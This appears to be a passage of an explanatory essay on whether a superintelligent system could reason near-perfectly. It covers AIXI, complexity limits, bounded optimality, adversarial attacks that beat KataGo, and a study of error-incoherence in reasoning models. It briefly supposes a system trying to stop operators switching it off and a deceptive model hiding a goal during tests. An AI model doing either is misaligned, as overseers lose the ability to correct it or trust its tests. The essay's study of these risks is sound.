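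Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the agent follows whatever policy the prior dictates to avoid "hell", where the reward is zero for ever. They proved that such a prior can make AIXI follow any policy a computer could follow, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small amount. In one of their examples, the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets every third digit right earns a third of the points, which is enough to keep AIXI following it, although guessing at random would earn half. AIXI reasons correctly here, in that it maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, but those beliefs stop it from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

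Leike and Hutter agree that their languages are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose them. But they know of no satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural. Requiring that programs translate easily into some standard language leaves open which language should be the standard.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed a version that approaches the best achievable results on average over time, whatever language it starts with, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. "Best achievable" also means the best from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent can meet this standard after walking into a trap. Hutter had already described the simplest trap, in which the first action leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 for ever and nothing indicates which action leads where, so no policy can do well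 in both versions of this world.

A system that had learned from human records would start with far better assumptions than an arbitrary programming language provides, so dogmatism this extreme seems unlikely. A milder form is more plausible. If a system avoids an untested option because it expects a disaster, its own experience won't show whether it was right, though avoiding the option will sometimes still be sensible.

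### An agent outside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but never has to think about their own brain, because it is not part of the game. AIXI is likewise separate from the world it reasons about. It considers only programs that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI, so none of these programs describes a world that contains AIXI.

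A real system is part of its world. It runs on processors that need power, and other agents may predict it or tamper with it. It is also smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of that world. Such a model would have to include the system, and therefore the model itself. In Demski and Garrabrant's words, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good, so it never learns from experience that it should recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities.

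Knowing its own program can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs about what it would get from each choice, and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so leads to more money. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Such a proof does exist. In logic, a statement of the form "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, simply because the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of this statement would lead the agent to take the $5, which would make the statement true. According to Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself. The agent will therefore find the proof and take the $5 if it searches for long enough, though it would have taken the $10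 if it had less time to think.

A designer could rewrite this agent, but the difficulty is more general. To compare its options, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each one, including actions it may be able to prove it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant knew of no settled theory of how it should do this.

Later work has made progress on representing the agent as part of its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most obvious fix, letting AIXI predict its own actions along with its observations. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, this version can fail to learn even a world that just repeats its last action back to it. A small correction to the probabilities lets it learn any deterministic world. They do not know whether the failure would occur if the agent chose its own actions.

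Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older repair called reflective AIXI. It gives the agent and the programs it considers access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what other programs with the same access will do. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. Reflective AIXI can therefore consider worlds that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) extends this approach to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two exact copies can then cooperate in a game where, under standard theory, each should betray the other.

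These results show that an ideal reasoner can represent itself, but it still needs unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation. Demski and Garrabrant accept that theorists may study a model nobody could run in order to understand systems that people can run. But they object that a system inside its world also has to solve problems that AIXI never faces, so approximating AIXI more closely would not be enough.

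### Why planning is hard for any machine

In AIXI's formula, every further step into the future adds another choice of action and another set of possible observations. Even without uncertainty, the number of plans grows very quickly. If an agent has ten options at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means comparing 10^*d* sequences of actions:

| Steps ahead | Sequences | At a billion a second | On a machine a million times faster |
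|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10^9 | 1 second | A millionth of a second |
| 15 | 10^15 | 12 days | 1 second |
| 21 | 10^21 | 32,000 years | 12 days |
| 27 | 10^27 | 32 billion years | 32,000 years |

A machine a million times faster sees only six steps further in the same time.

A problem with a large number of possibilities is not necessarily hard. Navigation software finds the fastest route across a country without listing every route, because it can discard most of them early. Complexity theorists therefore ask whether any method could avoid rapid growth in computing time. They call a problem easy, and put it in the class P, if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check in the same sense. For example, a school timetable is easy to check for clashes, but a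 timetable without clashes may be hard to find.

If P and NP were the same, every problem with easily checked solutions would also be easy to solve. Most theorists believe they are different, but nobody had proved this by early December 2026, as Quanta Magazine noted in *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. Raye points out in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that any difference would hold for every possible reasoner. A superintelligence could have much better rules of thumb for scheduling or planning than people do, but if P and NP differ, it couldn't make those problems easy in general.

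AIXI has to predict and to plan, and both tasks include NP-hard problems. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each influence. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Suppose 100 coin tosses set 100 switches, and a lamp lights exactly when the switches satisfy a long list of conditions. The probability that the lamp lights is above zero exactly when at least one setting satisfies them all. Anyone who could calculate this probability quickly could also tell quickly whether any of the roughly 10^30 settings works, which is a standard hard problem in NP.

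Planning can be harder still. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that, in a simple standard language for planning problems, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes all of NP. Some plans are also unavoidably long, whether or not P equals NP. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rule for solving it is easy to learn, but 64 discs require at least 2^64 − 1 moves, which would take about 585 years at a billion moves a second.

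Many of the other limits depend on unproved assumptions, which could turn out to be false. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve the switch problem grows exponentially with the number of switches. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. If it is false, faster methods exist, but they could still be too slow to put the problem in P.

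Defenders of near-perfect reasoning can also reply that hardness results describe the worst cases, which may be rare. Finding the shortest route that visits every point on a map is NP-hard, but in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues proved that one route through 85,900 points was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. Raye overlooks the difference between worst cases and ordinary ones when he concludes from Rice's theorem that a superintelligence could understand another one only by simulating it. The theorem implies that no general method can determine what every program will do, but it does not rule out analysing a particular program, which programmers do regularly.

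A system can also settle for a good answer instead of the best one. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1 per cent longer than necessary. This doesn't work for every problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in the worst case.

Good abstractions can help more than faster hardware. Suppose the system that has to deliver medicine to a hospital is planning twelve steps with ten options each, which makes 10^12 possible sequences. If it can divide the plan into three independent stages of four steps, it has to compare only 3 × 10^4, or 30,000. But the stages may not be independent. For example, the cheapest van in the first stage may be too heavy for a bridge in the third. The system has to judge which connections between stages it can safely ignore, and it can't check them all without going back to the 10^12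 sequences. Opponents can also look for the connections it ignores, and cryptographers design problems whose typical cases are hard.

### The best program for the hardware

Since no real machine can meet AIXI's standard, Russell and Subramanian propose a fairer one called bounded optimality, which judges a program as a whole, including its computing time. They first considered judging a machine by whether it chooses the best calculations to perform before each decision, but choosing them takes further calculation and is often harder than the original decision.

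The main example is an automatic mail sorter, which must read the address on each letter and send it to a bin before the next letter arrives. We can see how the standard works using numbers from one of the simpler examples. Suppose the next letter will arrive at a random moment within ten seconds. The sorter has three methods of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. An unsorted letter scores zero. If the sorter runs several methods in turn, it uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives.

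| Program | Calculation | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second method | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 5-second method | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7-second method | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 2-second method, then 5-second method | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

No other combination scores more than 0.25, so a program that scores 0.25 is bounded-optimal. A sorter that could use the best method instantly would score 0.7. On a machine ten times faster, the highest possible score rises to 0.65, which is close to that unbounded ideal. In the planning example, the same increase in speed would let the agent look only one step further ahead.

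Russell and Subramanian also show that a good program need not know in advance how much time it has. It can run the best method for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. On a machine four times faster, this program does at least as well as one designed for the actual pattern of deadlines, provided it receives a signal when time runs out.

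Russell and Subramanian's proofs cover simple machines, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when programs can vary more. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^67,108,864 programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these programs must play the best chess possible on that computer, but the researchers do not claim to know which. A superintelligence trying to become bounded-optimal would face a similar search for its best program.

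Even if it succeeded, "near-perfect" would mean only that no other program would do better on the same hardware. The best program would do almost as well as an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation on problems that are easy for the hardware, but it might still fail almost every time on a hard one. We could conclude more only if we also knew how hard the system's problems are and how much hardware it has.

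Most hardness results don't rule out instrumental efficiency, which only compares a system's strategies with those people can think of, because a problem that is hard for every reasoner is also hard for people. But someone who creates a problem may already know its answer. Suppose a system must open a vault whose lock requires the two prime factors of a very large number. The person who multiplied the primes already knows them, while the system may be unable to find them before the universe ends. If factoring is hard, that person knows a better strategy for opening the vault than any the system can work out.

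## Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

Opening the vault is a hard problem, but a system can also fail at an easy one if it misjudges the situation and nothing prompts it to look more closely. The best-studied example is KataGo, a free program for the board game Go that plays far better than any human, yet amateurs can learn to beat it. Poor memory, fatigue or missing information can't explain its mistakes, because it always has the exact position of the whole board and doesn't tire.

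### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For a given position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. The search then tries out continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly or that have gone well so far, and uses the network's estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. Each step of the search is called a visit. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and its network gradually got better at predicting which move the search would choose and who would win.

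*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo plays like one of Europe's top 100 players without any search, and better than any human from about 128 visits a move. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a head start of two stones. He also had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report, the two stones gave Shin a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of that game, but most experts had still expected him to lose the match.

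### A program trained to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It began by playing at random against an early, weak version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and deeper searches as its win rate rose.

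The first adversary exploited a loophole in the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would sometimes pass while behind under the rules for computer play. The researchers added a fixed rule to KataGo to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and protect the ring, but KataGo leaves it open to capture and loses so many stones at once that the game is decided. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

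The plan also worked against the original, unpatched KataGo, even when KataGo searched much further than it needed to beat the best humans:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97.3 per cent is too large to be. More search clearly helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

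A simplified example shows why search is slow to correct the network. Suppose capturing the ring takes four particular moves by the adversary, and the network gives each a 10 per cent probability. If the search followed these probabilities, about one continuation in 10,000 would include all four moves. A search of 4,096 continuations would probably miss the capture, while a search of ten million would find it about 1,000 times. The real search also shifts towards moves that turn out well, but only after it has found them. It may not find the capture until the capture is so close that the ring can't be saved.

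The adversary is otherwise a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. It depends little on looking ahead, since giving it more than 600 search visits a move did not improve its results. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

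A person who understood the plan did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked program on a public Go server. He even won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

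### Three attempts at repair

The weakness looks easy to fix, because a novice can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program against the attack by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contained such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others.

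Wu's training worked against the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against KataGo's December 2023 network, it won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Wu then added positions from the new attack to KataGo's training. The researchers responded with another adversary, which used a bigger, longer ring and won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

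They also found a weakness that had nothing to do with rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return, but can't because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position of the whole board. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though deeper search weakened it considerably. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But the rule rarely matters in ordinary games, where similar exchanges are usually harmless, so the network had little practice with harmful ones.

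For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. The last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, after about a quarter as much training computation as the defended program. Another new adversary won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Both new adversaries still used rings. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend, but the network seems to have learned the shapes one at a time.

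The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means it builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, if the network estimated a group's liberties by passing a running count from stone to stone, the count could go round a ring more than once and make the ring look safer than it is. A transformer can compare distant points on the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch. It reached the level of top human players with enough search, but it had the same weakness.

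| Defence | Against the original adversary | Against a new adversary, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions with rings | Defended well | Lost 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Defended well | Lost 42% |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% |

The last column shows that all three programs remained vulnerable even with deep search. It doesn't rank the defences, because the programs differed in strength and the adversaries differed in how much training they had.

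Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a different type of network did not help. A program that plays only against itself practises on the positions it tends to create. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, leaving one undefended does no harm, and the network never learns that it is dangerous. Wang and colleagues point to separate work in which Finbarr Timbers and others trained an opponent that beat a copy of a different program, AlphaZero, in 65 per cent of games at 800 visits. AlphaZero also learns by self-play but shares no code with KataGo, so a simple programming mistake is an unlikely explanation.

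Training against a wide variety of opponents might therefore work better. Letting the program keep learning while people use it might also help, because an attacker would no longer have a fixed target.

The weakness was still known among professionals in 2026. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described chaotic moves that a program passively follows until it collapses, and said this worked even when the program had a nine-stone head start. He was not describing a controlled test. By September, according to KataGo's website, its training had moved to transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might.

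### Whether an amateur should trust the program

According to Arbital, an ordinary player should trust a chess program's odd moves. KataGo deserves the same trust in almost every game, except when it has a vulnerable ring of stones. If it then plays elsewhere, an amateur who knows about the attack can correctly see that it should have protected its stones. KataGo is therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to that amateur, who can think of a better strategy than the one it chose, even though it would win nearly every ordinary game between them.

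KataGo is not epistemically efficient either, because people can predict the direction of its errors. At 4,096 visits, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of a game against the adversary. A spectator who knows the adversary's record should put that chance at about 3 per cent, and can make the same correction in the next game.

Efficiency is relative to a domain, so someone could defend the claim by excluding positions with rings. That would help if these positions arose only by accident, but opponents can create them on purpose. Suppose KataGo loses to an accidental ring in one game in 10,000. If one opponent in a hundred then learns to build rings and wins that way 90 per cent of the time, KataGo will lose to rings about 90 times as often, although its play has not changed. A record against ordinary opponents is therefore weak evidence of how a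 system will do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

A lack of known weaknesses is not strong evidence either. Wu released KataGo in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse their games. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did, about three years later. Until then, few people would have believed that an amateur could give a top program nine stones and win.

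### What a more general system could do

One interpretation is that blind spots come with learned judgement and greater ability will not necessarily remove them. KataGo could already beat other superhuman programs after the equivalent of 513 days of training on a single graphics processor. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days. The adversary that beat it also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through that training, but not against a much earlier one. More training had therefore failed to remove the weakness and may have created it, although the early version had weaknesses of its own.

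Blind spots should also be unusually easy to remove in Go, because the rules never change, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and every practice game is against an opponent trying to win. A superintelligent system would have much more to learn from than KataGo does, but it would also face far more kinds of unfamiliar situations.

The other interpretation is that KataGo fails because it is so limited. The copy that played the adversary could not learn from its defeats, so it began the thousandth game as vulnerable as the first. A general reasoner that kept losing in the same way could stop and study why. It could also search more deeply when an opponent's moves made no sense, which would have defeated some of the attacks. The weakness was not obvious either, since finding it took a program with free use of KataGo's network and up to 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training.

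A general reasoner could attack a copy of itself and repair the weaknesses it found. In the nine rounds that Tseng and colleagues ran, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so most of the computation would probably go into searching for weaknesses. Their final program still lost to new rings, but it had learned only from examples. A novice who hears why a ring is dangerous can defend one of any shape. A system that understood the same explanation should be able to do the same, and today's language models already reason about explanations in a way that KataGo can't. This reply is convincing for weaknesses that the system knows about.

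The argument is less convincing when the system has not yet found the weakness. KataGo stays confident that it is winning until the game is almost over, and a general reasoner with a similar blind spot might also see no reason to look more closely. It would have to discover the problem in its own tests or by losing. Losing a game of Go does little harm, but a system trying to stop its operators from switching it off might not get a second attempt.

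The operators would have to find the weakness first. Pelrine did not need access to the program he beat on the public server, because he had learned the plan from games against KataGo, which shared the weakness. People who wanted to exploit a superintelligent system would likewise need something to practise on, either a similar system or a saved copy that did not learn between attempts. Its developers would normally have such copies and could search them for blind spots before the system went into use, with a program like Wang and colleagues' adversary doing most of the searching.

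## Experiments on whether models' errors are consistent or random

KataGo consistently loses to the ring attack, so opponents can exploit the weakness. A system can also make mistakes at random, failing a task on one attempt and succeeding on the next. Such mistakes are harder to exploit, but a system that gives different answers to a question with one right answer must be wrong at least some of the time.

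In 2023 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that inconsistency grows with intelligence, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. Humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine their own plans, whereas many arguments about superintelligence assume a system that pursues one goal single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein tested his theory with a small survey. Four people each made a list of either AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans or human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behaviour fits pursuing a single consistent set of goals. None of the participants knew what he expected to find.

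In every category, the more intelligent one group considered an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to consider it. But members of the second group disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may find it harder to recognise the goals of a more intelligent creature. A crow may be as single-minded as a sea anemone and only look more erratic because it does more things that we don't understand. The survey recorded opinions, so he and others then measured how AI models behave.

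### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

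error-incoherence = variance / error

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that its answers vary but are correct on average.

Suppose a question has four options, the correct answer is A, and two models each choose A 40 per cent of the time. When they are wrong, the first model always chooses B, while the second chooses B, C and D equally often. To calculate the Brier score, a standard measure of error, we write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, then add up the squared differences from the correct list (1, 0, 0, 0). A wrong answer differs in two places and scores 2, so both models have an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The first model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which gives a squared bias of 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 of its error is variance.

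| Model | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B when wrong | (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| B, C or D when wrong | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

The main results for multiple-choice questions use a similar measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, and the Brier score gave the same pattern.

The measure has a simpler meaning for programming tasks, where a model's code either passes a test or fails it. If the code passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*. Over many tests of equal weight, error-incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would become a pass if the model tried again. Suppose two models both pass half the time overall. The first always passes the same half of the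 tests, so trying again never helps and its error-incoherence is 0. The second has an even chance of passing each test, so a second attempt would turn half its failures into passes on average, giving it an error-incoherence of 0.5.

A higher score doesn't mean a worse model, because the measure ignores the size of the error:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
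| Weaker | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Better | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The better model has less bias, less variance and a fifth as much total error, but its error-incoherence is two and a half times as high. How close a system comes to perfect reasoning depends on its total error. The random share of that error matters for deciding what to do about the errors that remain, since trying again can help only with random errors.

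Error-incoherence also has little to do with coherence in the sense of obeying the axioms of rational choice. The agent that prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A has contradictory preferences, but its choices have no variance, because it makes the same choice whenever it gets the same offer.

### The models and their tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of various sizes. These were among the leading reasoning models when the researchers did the work in summer 2025. Far more capable models have appeared since, and the results may not hold for them.

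The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairs to real software, checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench). The models also answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers to one safety question almost every time it was asked, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

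They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and collected three answers with each set. Some of the variance therefore comes from the models' sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the prompt, as well as from chance in generating text. The researchers also let the companies' models divide their probability between the options, so an unsure model did not have to guess.

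### Longer reasoning

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning. The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and found this increase in every model they tested. Error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions a model took on SWE-bench. When models answered safety questions in their own words, the answers varied more in meaning after longer reasoning.

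Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent, so difficulty can't explain that difference.

The comparison still doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it is confused or has already made a mistake. Another experiment suggests that this is at least part of the explanation. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the inconsistency, a larger budget should have made it worse. The researchers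 think a larger budget may help models notice and correct their mistakes. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but found no clear pattern.

### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every difficulty level. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, because bias fell faster than variance, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did. When the researchers grouped GPQA questions by reasoning length, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

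They also trained small transformers, with between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable weights, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each transformer learned from examples of the optimiser's steps, then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. The larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

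In this experiment, however, the variance is between different starting points. The transformers always took the step to which they gave the highest probability, so starting again from the same point would have produced exactly the same path. If a transformer always went wrong on one side of the bowl, for example, that could count as variance even though the error was consistent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would give different answers to the same question.

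### Averaging over attempts

Random errors tend to cancel out when a model combines several attempts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divided the variance by *E* and left the bias unchanged, as expected from statistical theory.

Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08. Its error is 0.10, and its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging eight answers reduces the variance to 0.01, the error to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to about 0.33. Averaging 32 answers reduces the error to 0.0225, but no amount of averaging will reduce it below 0.02.

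This is a good argument for the view that a superintelligent system would reason almost perfectly, because a machine with enough computation can remove most of its random error by running many copies of itself on the same question. Hägele and colleagues object that this is impractical for actions in the real world, because an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. But it can often compare plans before acting. The system that has to deliver medicine to a hospital can estimate the risk of each road 32 times and average the results before it sends out its only van.

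Plans are harder to average than numbers. If half the copies choose the mountain road and half choose the coast road, a route between the two may be impassable. The copies would have to vote or judge each other's plans, which wouldn't correct a mistake in judgement that they all share. For example, every copy of KataGo would fail to defend the same ring of stones.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

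Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but the reactor melts down because the AI gets distracted by French poetry.

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, on the forum LessWrong, criticises both the word "incoherent" and the paper's conclusion. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. But by the researchers' measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. One commenter suggested that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, in that its parts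 work together less well, but that it is far more capable.

One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether its errors within a single attempt are related, neither of which the study measured. The researchers then revised the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* to state that models' failures, rather than the models themselves, become more incoherent the longer the models reason. In the blog post, they changed a heading about "supercoherence" to refer only to errors and called their results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. They admitted that they had put the post together hastily and that parts of it overstated the implications for superintelligence.

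The critic had also argued that the results for model size were mixed and mostly pointed towards greater consistency. With Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. The researchers did not concede this point, replying that two of their three comparisons, the survey and the small transformers, linked greater intelligence to greater incoherence. The critic's argument is stronger. The survey measured opinions and the transformers' scatter was between starting points, so the language models are the best evidence, and their results depend on the difficulty of the question.

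The result for length is the strongest in the study, and it could have turned out otherwise. Another commenter thought it was obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes, but more mistakes don't automatically mean a larger random share. On a single programming test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it falls as the test gets harder and reaches zero when the model always fails. The random share can rise with difficulty only if the pattern of failures changes as well as their number.

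Another objection was that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time, can't be outguessed, but a test that marked "rock" as the right answer would count most of those choices as random errors. The objection doesn't affect the results for questions with one correct answer, but it limits how far the measure can extend to negotiation, creative work or conflict, where a superintelligent system might have good reasons to vary what it does.

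The deepest disagreement is about whether tests of error-incoherence would reveal a deceptive model. A model that hid an unwanted goal might behave well in every test and make only small, random errors, so its error-incoherence would be high until it acted on the goal. The researchers replied that such a model would have high bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. It would have high bias once it acted on the goal, but a test can only measure errors that occur during the test.

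One commenter offered a partial defence. Some theorists expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than the goals its developers intended. Such an AI would pursue the wrong goal competently, so it would tend to fail in the same way each time. The commenter argued that mostly random failures are therefore some evidence against this view, but "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

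### Three ways to lose consistency

Another critic argued that error-incoherence combines failures with different causes. Suppose an AI agent prescribes amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to penicillin. It may have read about the allergy early in a long task and lost track of it, never opened the part of the file that mentions it, or considered the allergy but misjudged the risk.

Simple tests could tell these kinds of mistake apart. If repeating the note about the allergy just before the decision prevents the mistake, the agent had lost track of it. If prompting the agent to look for missing information prevents the mistake, it had failed to check. If neither prevents the mistake, it is an error of judgement or values. The critic expected lost information to account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks but did not run the tests.

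The second and third kinds need not be random. An agent that never checks for allergies will make the same mistake with every allergic patient, which counts as bias. Losing track of information is more likely to cause variance, since small differences between attempts can determine whether the agent recalls the note in time. If the critic is right, better notes and searches would make agents more consistent on long tasks without changing the model's judgement.

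### What training for long tasks selects

Some readers found it absurd that capable models should be becoming less coherent, since AI companies are working to build agents that can do longer and longer tasks without going off track. The researchers replied that companies train models to make fewer errors, but don't particularly train them to change how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance. A score that rewards success does penalise a random failure exactly as much as a consistent one.

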